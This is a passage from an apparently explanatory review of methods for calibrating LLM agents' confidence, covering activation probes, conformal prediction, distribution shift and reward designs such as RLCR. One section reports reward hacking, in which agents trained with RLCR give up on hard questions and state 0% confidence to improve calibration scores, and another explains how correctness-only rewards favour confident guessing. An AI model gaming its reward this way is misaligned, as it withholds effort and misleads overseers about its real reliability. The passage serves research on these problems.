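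The experiments covered Qwen2.5-Coder with 7 and 14 billion parameters and DeepSeek-Coder with 6.7 billion, on 200 Bash tasks, 1,014 SQL tasks and 971 Python tasks. The agents had at most ten turns. The figures are averages of the nine published results for each method.

| | AUROC | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability, rescaled | 0.55 | 0.220 | 0.036 |
| HTC | 0.70 | 0.200 | 0.055 |
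| Movement of the internal state | 0.70 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| Action probe | 0.76 | 0.179 | 0.042 |

The action probe's AUROC was 0.03 to 0.14 higher than HTC's in eight of the nine comparisons, all except DeepSeek on Bash. The measures of movement were no better than HTC on average, so the result depends on which part of the internal state a developer reads. Mammen and colleagues report that an internal method was best in all nine cases, but this is true only if we pick the better of their two methods each time. The rescaled token probabilities had the lowest ECE but almost no discrimination.

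The researchers suggest that the probe could stop an agent before a bad action runs. They haven't shown this, because the probe used activations averaged over finished attempts. They also trained and tested it separately for each model and benchmark.

The methods differ more in the access and labels they require than in computing time.

| Method | Access to the model | Labelled runs | Extra work during a run |
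|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Text | None | One line per step |
| Rescaled stated confidence | Text | 25 to 200 in Lin and colleagues' test | One line per step |
| HTC | Token probabilities | 100 to 400 in the comparison on SimpleQA | Almost none |
| Action probe | Activations | 200 to 1,014 per benchmark | Under 0.05 milliseconds per action, by the researchers' estimate |
| Repeated sampling | Text | None | Several answers at every step |

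Lin and colleagues consider repeated sampling more suitable for offline evaluation because it takes too much compute over long runs. On present evidence, the action probe is the best choice for anyone running a small open model on coding tasks. Users of a closed model may see only its text, in which case they can use only stated confidence, the step number and rescaling.

### Guarantees from conformal prediction

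Conformal prediction returns a set of answers instead of a probability, and guarantees that the set contains the right answer at a chosen rate. Suppose the travel assistant has 99 past bookings for which the user later confirmed the right flight. The developer wants the set to contain the right flight at least 90% of the time.

The developer gives each of the 99 past bookings a score, which is higher when the assistant was less confident in the right flight, and uses the 90th smallest score as the threshold. For a new request, the assistant keeps every flight whose score is at or below the threshold. It can book if one flight remains and ask the user if several do.

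The guarantee assumes that the new booking is exchangeable with the old ones, which means that any order of the 100 bookings would have been equally likely. The right flight's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. In general, with $n$ past cases and an allowed error rate $\alpha$, the threshold $\hat q$ is the score with rank $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$. If there are no ties, the new score $r_{n+1}$ satisfies

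$$1-\alpha\le P(r_{n+1}\le\hat q)\le 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}.$$

The guarantee holds even if the assistant's confidence is badly calibrated, but poor confidence scores produce long lists of flights. The guarantee is also an average over bookings, so the list could contain the right flight 99% of the time for direct routes and much less often for complicated ones.

Earlier researchers applied the same idea to longer answers by removing doubtful claims one at a time, which can break an argument. If an assistant deletes "the workshop starts at 2 p.m." but keeps "so landing at noon is early enough", the reader can't check the second claim. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) therefore requires each claim to follow from the claims before it, the question and accepted facts. This standard, "coherent factuality", is stricter than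 consistency among claims, because a consistent story built on a false premise fails it.

One method splits an answer into claims and has GPT-4o draw a graph of which claims depend on which. It considers only sets of claims that include every claim their members depend on. Conformal prediction sets the risk threshold for removing claims. On mathematical reasoning problems, 90% of the filtered answers met the standard while the method kept at least 80% of the original claims. Filters that ignored the graph did not achieve the promised rate.

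The guarantee for a filtered answer depends on GPT-4o drawing the graph correctly, which the researchers could check only empirically. It also covers only the claims that remain after filtering. A sound argument stays sound when its last steps are removed, so a filtered answer can meet the standard without reaching a conclusion.

Agents pose a further problem because each step in a run depends on earlier ones, so the steps aren't exchangeable. A developer can treat whole tasks as the units instead, if future tasks resemble past ones. According to Lin and colleagues, guarantees for the steps of a run are an open problem.

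### When the model, tools or tasks change

A rule fitted to past tasks can fail simply because new tasks are harder. Overall, 35% of the 40 bookings above succeeded. Suppose the rate drops to 20%, but the assistant's ratings of successful bookings, and of failed ones, are distributed as before. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit* notes that the literature on such shifts provides corrections. The usual one multiplies the odds of each prediction by the new overall odds of success divided by the old:

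$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{0.20/0.80}{0.35/0.65}.$$

A booking that the old rule put at 50% should now get 32%.

HTC's transfer tests show a similar failure. After training on the multiple-choice questions of MMLU-Pro, the reduced version ranked runs on Humanity's Last Exam as well as a version trained on that benchmark, with an AUROC of 0.645 against 0.644, but its ECE was 0.504 against 0.031. Since the ranking was still as good, Platt scaling with some outcomes from the new benchmark might correct most of the error. Rescaling wouldn't be enough for the move from SimpleQA to GPQA, because the ranking also got worse, with the AUROC falling from 0.706 to 0.629 as the ECE rose from 0.102 to 0.304.

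Predictors transferred well between more similar tasks. One trained on SimpleQA did slightly better on HotpotQA than one trained on HotpotQA itself. Zhang and colleagues also trained a general predictor on seven benchmarks and tested it on GAIA. It had a lower ECE than a predictor trained on GAIA (0.118 versus 0.142), but a worse Brier score and AUROC. The general predictor is a reasonable starting point for a developer with no labelled runs, but it doesn't replace them.

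Conformal guarantees fail under similar changes. *SCOPE* (2026) applies them to language models that judge other models' answers. A threshold set on an easier benchmark allowed error rates of up to 20% on a harder one, although the target was 10%. A threshold set on the harder benchmark made the system too cautious on the easier one. In *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026), two models still classified 77% to 78% of network traffic correctly on a new dataset, but their conformal sets never contained the right answer because their confidence no longer reached the old threshold. The sets were empty for at least 96% of inputs, which an operator could notice at once without knowing any correct answers.

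A new model version can break a calibration rule even when the tasks stay the same. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) explains how this happens when one model scores another's answers. If the new version writes in a style that the judge model favors, a score of 0.8 no longer indicates the same quality. The same could happen when an updated agent reports 90% confidence where the old one reported 70%. In *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026), a separate confidence model carried over well between training stages of the model whose confidence it estimated. Its results were less consistent on versions whose training had probably changed their internal representations more. A probe of internal states could therefore be especially vulnerable to an update.

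None of these studies changed only an agent's tools, but Xuan and colleagues' search results suggest how inaccurate a calibration rule could become after such a change. Their agent was right more than twice as often with a commercial search engine as with an old copy of Wikipedia. If it had stated the same confidence with both, a rule fitted to the Wikipedia results would have set its confidence about 41 points too low with the search engine.

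*Causal Judge Evaluation* proposes collecting some outcomes from the new system and testing whether the average prediction error is zero. With 50 tasks, this test would reliably detect only average errors of roughly 15 to 20 points or more. It can also miss errors that cancel out, such as underconfidence early in a run and overconfidence later.

Another option is to keep updating the calibration rule as outcomes arrive. *MARGIN* (2026) does this, and after a switch from one coding benchmark to a harder one, its ECE was 0.13, compared with 0.15 for a continuously updated version of Platt scaling. The improvement is modest, and both methods need the outcomes of the new tasks. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) uses agreement between a model's own answers, so it doesn't need correct answers to learn from. Its main method kept the ECE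 at 0.08 when the language of mathematics problems changed, compared with 0.14 for raw token probabilities. But a variant based on token probabilities did worse than no calibration when the type of problem changed.

### Separate rules for memories, inferences, intent and tool results

With a single calibration rule for all its claims, an agent's confidence can be correct on average but wrong for every kind of claim. Suppose the travel assistant gives 90% confidence to each of 100 stored notes, of which 60 are true, and each of 100 database results, of which 96 are true. A single rule would change every 90% to 78%. Separate rules would give 60% to the notes and 96% to the database results. They would also raise the AUROC from 0.5 to 0.76, because they use the source of each claim.

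There is little sign that anyone has tried this for all four sources. Lin and colleagues reviewed 120 papers published by early July 2026 and list the mixing of several sources of uncertainty in one score as an open problem. Some researchers have proposed that each component of an agent report its own probabilities for the rest of the system to combine, but no agent in the 120 papers does this. Matsnev's agents gave separate scores for the request and the action, but nobody fitted those scores to outcomes. The confidence fields in memory systems are also mostly untested.

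The ALFWorld runs give a good reason to try it. Qwen and Llama were underconfident about individual steps throughout the runs, but late in the runs they were overconfident about the whole task. A rule that lowered all of an agent's confidences would have improved the late estimates for the whole task but made the estimates for individual steps worse.

The main obstacle is finding out which claims were right, especially claims about intent. Splitting a few hundred labelled cases among four rules also leaves each rule with less data, so a developer might start with one shared rule and adjust it for each source only as evidence accumulates.

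The agent would then have to combine the four corrected numbers. In another experiment by Lin and colleagues, models answered chains of four unrelated questions. The ECE was 0.16 to 0.20 for single questions, but 0.36 to 0.53 for whole chains when the four confidences were multiplied. In the one condition where errors measurably clustered, overconfidence in single answers added 0.47 to the estimated chance of success, while ignoring the clustering added only 0.05. Correcting each number first would therefore have removed most of that error. But an agent's claims are seldom as unrelated as those questions, and the agent could not tell from four separately calibrated numbers that all four claims depend on one mistaken note.

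## Can training make a model report its confidence accurately?

Training can make a model's stated confidence much more accurate if the reward depends on how well that confidence matches the outcome. It can also improve discrimination, which rescaling can't do. The gains are smaller on unfamiliar tasks, and nearly all the evidence comes from small open models answering questions with known answers.

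### Why guessing pays

Developers usually train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Suppose someone asks a model when a small museum in Lisbon opened, and its best guess has a 20% chance of being right. Guessing gets an average reward of 0.2 and "I don't know" gets 0, so training favors guessing, however small the chance of being right. Any confidence the model states doesn't affect the reward, so training doesn't favor saying 20% over saying 100%.

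Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, make the same argument about the tests that developers use to compare models. They prove that if a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined are scored this way. The tenth, WildBench, uses a scale from 1 to 10, but may rate "I don't know" below a passable answer that contains false claims.

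Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. The first responds "I don't know" to the other 40, while the second guesses and gets 10 of them right. The second scores 70 points to the first's 60, even though it also makes 30 false statements.

Kalai and colleagues propose that each question should state a confidence target $t$ and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. If the chance of being right is $p$, answering then earns on average

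$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only when $p$ is above $t$. At a target of 75%, a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The paper gives 2, which belongs to a target of 67%.) The guessing model would now score $70-90=-20$, and the cautious one would keep its 60.

### Rewarding an accurate confidence

Damani and colleagues leave the model to answer every question but make the reward depend on its stated confidence. Their method is called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). If the outcome $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the model states confidence $q$, the reward is

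$$R=z-(q-z)^2.$$

A right answer earns $2q-q^2$ and a wrong one earns $-q^2$. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$p(2q-q^2)-(1-p)q^2=p^2-(q-p)^2.$$

The model therefore maximizes its expected reward by reporting $q=p$, which gives $p^2$. Because $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model also does better by choosing answers that are more likely to be right. If it reports its confidence honestly, an answer with an 80% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.64, while one with a 60% chance has an expected reward of 0.36. Claiming 100% confidence in the second answer would reduce its expected reward to 0.20.

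The reward needs the correctness term because, with only the squared error, an honest answer at 60% confidence would average $-0.24$, while a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence would score 0. Some proper scoring rules fail even with the correctness term. If the logarithmic rule replaced the squared error, the honest answer would average about $-0.07$, which is still below the deliberately wrong answer's 0. Damani and colleagues show that a suitably weighted version of the reward works with any bounded proper rule, but the logarithmic rule's penalty is unbounded.

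The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each with eight passages. One third of the questions came with both passages needed for the answer, one third with only one, and one third with neither, so low confidence was often warranted. Each cell of the table gives accuracy, ECE and AUROC.

| | HotpotQA | Six unfamiliar benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7%, 0.53, 0.54 | 53.3%, 0.40, 0.54 |
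| Reward for correctness only | 63.0%, 0.37, 0.50 | 53.9%, 0.46, 0.50 |
| The same, with a second model rating the answers | 63.0%, 0.07, 0.66 | 53.9%, 0.24, 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1%, 0.03, 0.69 | 56.2%, 0.21, 0.68 |

The second row supports the argument about guessing. On the unfamiliar benchmarks, the correctness reward hardly changed accuracy but made calibration worse. On HotpotQA, the model now claimed near-certainty about everything, so the ECE fell only because accuracy rose by 23 points.

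RLCR almost eliminated the expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA but lowered accuracy by one point. On unfamiliar benchmarks it halved the ECE to 0.21, which is still too high to take the model's stated confidence at face value.

The results were weaker when Damani and colleagues trained the model on mathematics. RLCR reduced the ECE on familiar problems from 0.26 to 0.10, but using a second model to rate the answers matched that ECE and gave a better AUROC (0.78 against 0.67). On five unfamiliar benchmarks, RLCR had an ECE of 0.25, about half that of a model trained with the correctness reward. Showing the model 500 examples of how to analyse its uncertainty before the main training lowered the ECE to 0.18, but accuracy on those benchmarks fell from 50.9% to 43.8%.

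The reward mattered more than instructions to think about uncertainty. Adding those instructions to the model trained with the correctness reward lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. Removing the written analysis from RLCR raised its ECE to 0.09 and shortened its output by more than half.

### Keeping right answers above wrong ones

RLCR gives a model little reason to improve a poor answer. Raising the answer's chance of being right from 5% to 10% adds 0.05 to the expected reward for correctness, but only 0.0075 to the expected RLCR reward. On a hard question, a model that gives up and reports 0% confidence loses almost no reward. At 0% confidence, right and wrong answers also get the same reward.

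Xuan and colleagues, whose pilot study compared search and code tools, changed the reward for agents that use tools. Their framework is called Calibration Agentic RL, and its margin-separated reward is

$$R=\begin{cases}1+\beta_1\big(1-(1-q)^2\big) & \text{if the answer is right}\\ -\beta_2q^2 & \text{if it is wrong.}\end{cases}$$

With positive weights $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, every right answer earns at least 1 and no wrong answer earns more than 0. To find the best report, we set the derivative of the expected reward to zero:

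$$2p\beta_1(1-q)-2(1-p)\beta_2q=0,\qquad q=\frac{\beta_1p}{\beta_1p+\beta_2(1-p)}.$$

For any $p$ between 0 and 1, this equals $p$ only if the two weights are equal. An agent with a 60% chance of being right would do best to claim 75% if $\beta_1$ were twice $\beta_2$, and 43% if $\beta_2$ were twice $\beta_1$. Xuan and colleagues require only that both weights be positive and don't state the values they used, so it is unclear whether their reward favoured accurate reports.

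With equal weights $\beta$, the reward becomes $(1+\beta)z-\beta(q-z)^2$, which is RLCR with less weight on the confidence term. The expected reward for an honest report is $p+\beta p^2$, so improving even a poor answer increases the expected reward.

The researchers trained three Qwen models to search a copy of Wikipedia, using questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA. For the unfamiliar test, they used SimpleQA-verified, a set of 1,000 factual questions. Each cell again shows accuracy, ECE and AUROC.

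| | Natural Questions | SimpleQA-verified |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, correctness reward | 43.1%, 0.53, 0.60 | 34.8%, 0.61, 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, RLCR | 22.3%, 0.09, 0.94 | 21.2%, 0.03, 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, margin-separated | 45.5%, 0.30, 0.70 | 36.6%, 0.19, 0.76 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, correctness reward | 61.1%, 0.36, 0.56 | 40.7%, 0.44, 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RLCR | 65.2%, 0.22, 0.69 | 24.4%, 0.05, 0.94 |
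| Qwen2.5-7B, margin-separated | 69.3%, 0.24, 0.64 | 40.9%, 0.15, 0.84 |
| Qwen3-4B, correctness reward | 45.7%, 0.45, 0.63 | 42.2%, 0.29, 0.87 |
| Qwen3-4B, RLCR | 28.5%, 0.12, 0.92 | 33.1%, 0.04, 0.97 |
| Qwen3-4B, margin-separated | 45.5%, 0.27, 0.72 | 41.8%, 0.11, 0.93 |

RLCR gives the best calibration and discrimination in almost every group, but it often severely reduces accuracy. Xuan and colleagues call this reward hacking. An agent can give up on hard questions and report 0% confidence in its answers to them, which makes many of its wrong answers easy to separate from the right ones.

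Training with the margin-separated reward kept accuracy close to or above the level reached with the correctness reward. It reduced the ECE by up to 68%, from 0.61 to 0.19 for the 3-billion-parameter model on SimpleQA-verified, and raised the AUROC by up to 17%, from 0.60 to 0.70 for the same model on Natural Questions.

The AUROC is the better evidence that training helped, because it rose in all nine combinations of model and benchmark. The rescaling baseline was too weak for a fair test of calibration. Xuan and colleagues fixed the temperature at 1.5 instead of fitting it to past outcomes, which lowered the 0.61 only to 0.58. Another baseline, MASH, which penalizes excessive searching, reached 0.59.

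The researchers also tested RLCR with one third of the usual weight on the squared error. Like the margin-separated reward, this version scores right answers above wrong ones, and it restored most of the lost accuracy. Models trained with the margin-separated reward were more accurate and better calibrated in all nine comparisons, but often only slightly, so most of the benefit may come from giving correctness more weight.

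Training with the margin-separated reward lowered the 3-billion-parameter agent's expected calibration error from 0.15 to 0.06 on MATH-500, where the agent used a code interpreter. With the same tool on the harder AIME 2024 problems, the error was still 0.57, down from 0.69.

### Risk thresholds, confidence targets and confidence in the reasoning

Other researchers have changed what the model reports or what the reward measures. In the table, $t$ is a confidence target, $q$ is confidence in the answer and $r$ is confidence in the reasoning behind it.

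| Method | What the model gives | Reward if right | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviourally calibrated RL | An answer and $q$ | $2q-q^2$ | $-q^2$ |
| Explicit confidence targets | An answer or "I don't know" (which earns 0), given $t$ | $1$ | $-t/(1-t)$ |
| RL-ARC | An answer, $q$ and $r$ | $2q-q^2-\lambda_1(q-r)^2$ | $-q^2-\lambda_2r^2$ |

The first row is the RLCR reward, but Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, reach it by another route. They imagine a user who wants an answer only when the model's confidence is at least $t$. They give a right answer 1, a wrong one $-1$ and a refusal $2t-1$, which makes answering worthwhile only when $p$ is above $t$. If every threshold is equally likely, the average reward for stating $q$ is

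$$\int_0^q(2z-1)\,dt+\int_q^1(2t-1)\,dt=2qz-q^2.$$

So RLCR also suits a developer who doesn't know how cautious the user will be.

Wu and colleagues used this reward to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics. On BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard problems, the model's AUROC was 0.90, compared with 0.79 when trained with a correctness reward. Its calibration error, measured with a smoothed version of the ECE, was 0.18 instead of 0.56, and its accuracy was slightly higher. GPT-5 solved far more of the problems but had an AUROC of only 0.71.

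The same model also improved on SimpleQA's factual questions without training on them. Its AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.70 and its calibration error fell from 0.82 to 0.46. Wu and colleagues describe calibration as a transferable skill and call this error comparable to that of Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It was close to Gemini's 0.45, but Grok's was 0.31. The trained model got only 6% of the answers right, so an error of 0.46 implies that its stated confidence still averaged roughly 50%.

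An initial attempt put a random confidence threshold in each prompt and applied the penalty for wrong answers proposed by Kalai and colleagues, but the model's refusals hardly varied with the threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces this failure to the training algorithm. The algorithm has the model attempt each question several times, then subtracts the average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose half of the attempts are wrong and half are refusals. The rewards are $-1$ and 0 at a threshold of 50%, and $-9$ and 0 at 90%. After the subtraction and division, both pairs become $-1$ and $+1$, so the larger penalty has no effect.

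He and colleagues removed the division and multiplied all rewards by $(1-t)^b$, raising $b$ from 0 to 1 during training, to keep the huge penalties at high targets from making training unstable. This doesn't change when answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining. After this training, as the target rose from 10% to 90%, their 4-billion-parameter model's average abstention across eight benchmarks rose from about 19% to 49%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 68% to 81%, which was still below the 90% target.

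They also applied a simple threshold to the confidence stated by models trained with RLCR. On a score that counts correct answers as well as mistakes, RLCR did better with the 4-billion-parameter model (0.235 against 0.214), while explicit targets did better with a 30-billion-parameter model (0.261 against 0.236). On SimpleQA-verified, both versions of the larger model fell short of their targets by about 37 points on average.

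Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, add the model's confidence in its own reasoning. If the answer is right, the reward falls when the two confidences differ. If it is wrong, the reward falls further when the model was confident in its reasoning. With both weights positive, the best report satisfies

$$q=p-(1-p)\lambda_2r,$$

which is below $p$ whenever the outcome is uncertain. If both weights were 1, a model with a 60% chance of being right would do best to say 48%.

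This bias towards caution may help on unfamiliar tasks, where models tend to be overconfident. After mathematics training, Qwen2.5-7B's average ECE on six unfamiliar benchmarks was 0.16 with RL-ARC, 0.20 with RLCR and 0.50 with the correctness reward. Accuracy was similar, at 47.3%, 46.0% and 47.6% respectively. But the AUROC was 0.54 with both RL-ARC and RLCR, which is close to chance, so the model had mostly learned to state lower confidence. Qwen3-8B was better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones, with an AUROC of 0.69 for RL-ARC and 0.66 for RLCR.

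### Memories and wishes that nobody can check

All these rewards require someone to decide whether an answer was right. That is easy for mathematics and short factual questions, which make up most of the training data. Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't cover long reports or plans, where correctness may be unclear or feedback may arrive late. Developers also often lack known correct answers for stored memories and user intent.

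If the developer uses an imperfect substitute for correctness, the model learns to predict the substitute. Suppose the travel assistant is rewarded according to whether the user keeps the ticket. All users who get the right ticket keep it, but so do 30% of those who get the wrong one. If the assistant has a 60% chance of buying the right ticket, its best report is $0.60+0.40\times0.30=72\%$. Automatic grading can have the same effect because a language model acting as judge sometimes accepts a wrong answer, as Kalai and colleagues note.

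Invented users could supply the missing answers, because their addresses and preferences are known in advance. None of these training experiments used invented users to train confidence about memories or intent. The closest evidence comes from training on mathematics and testing on factual questions, where confidence became more accurate but remained far too high.

### One score for several beliefs

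Even a reliable score for the final result doesn't show which belief was wrong. The four steps of the earlier task have a 60%, 95%, 95% and 99% chance of being right, which gives the task a 54% chance of success. If the reward depends only on the product of the agent's four confidences, reporting about 86% for every step earns as much as reporting the true values. The agent's confidence in the task would then be calibrated, but its confidence in the weakest step would be 26 points too high.

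Wu and colleagues found this problem when they trained a model to rate its confidence in each claim in its solutions but rewarded only the combined confidence. When they combined the ratings by multiplying them, the calibration error on BeyondAIME was 0.17 for whole solutions and 0.31 for individual claims. Using the lowest rating instead, which encourages the model to identify the weakest claim, reduced the error for claims to 0.26 but raised the error for whole solutions to 0.22.

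Both versions rated claims better than the untrained model, whose error was 0.46, so the model learned something about individual claims from training on the final score. However, GPT-5 judged which claims were right and could see whether the final answer was correct, which may have influenced its judgments. Lee and Lee also report better calibrated confidence in the reasoning, but they too used a language model as the judge and warn that it makes mistakes.

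Wu and colleagues also examined a critic, a network that predicts the final reward as the model writes. Its predictions for whole solutions were very well calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.06 on BeyondAIME. But its prediction fell when the model identified a contradiction, rather than at the earlier step that had caused it. Such a critic could help an agent decide whether to continue a task, but it couldn't reliably identify the memory or inference that needs correcting.

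### Has the model learned a probability or a manner of speaking?

A model could improve its ECE by reporting lower confidence without getting better at recognizing its mistakes. Qwen2.5-7B's results on unfamiliar tasks in Lee and Lee's tests look much like this. The agents trained with the margin-separated reward also improved their AUROC, so they did get better at telling their mistakes from their correct answers.

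Those agents may still not have learned to state graded probabilities. If an agent states only 0% or 100% confidence, its ECE and Brier score are equal. For the 3- and 4-billion-parameter agents trained with the margin-separated reward, the two scores differ by no more than 0.003 on any of the three search benchmarks. Most likely, these agents mostly sorted their answers into "right" and "wrong". That would help a user choose which answers to check, but the agents would be unable to express 60% confidence in a remembered preference.

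The RLCR model that He and colleagues tested used only multiples of 10%, although its prompt allowed finer values. This rounding is a habit in how the model states its confidence, but it does little harm to calibration. The model trained by Damani and colleagues had a more serious problem. On unfamiliar questions, it often assigned contradictory answers confidences that added up to more than 100%, though on HotpotQA the totals were close to 100%.

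Explicit confidence targets provide a more direct test, because the model has to decline to answer when its confidence is below the target. He and colleagues raised the target in steps of one percentage point on two sets of AIME problems. Wrong answers fell much faster than right ones, and at low targets the share of right answers barely changed. A general tendency to refuse would have reduced both at similar rates, so the model must have had some ability to recognize which answers were likely to be wrong.
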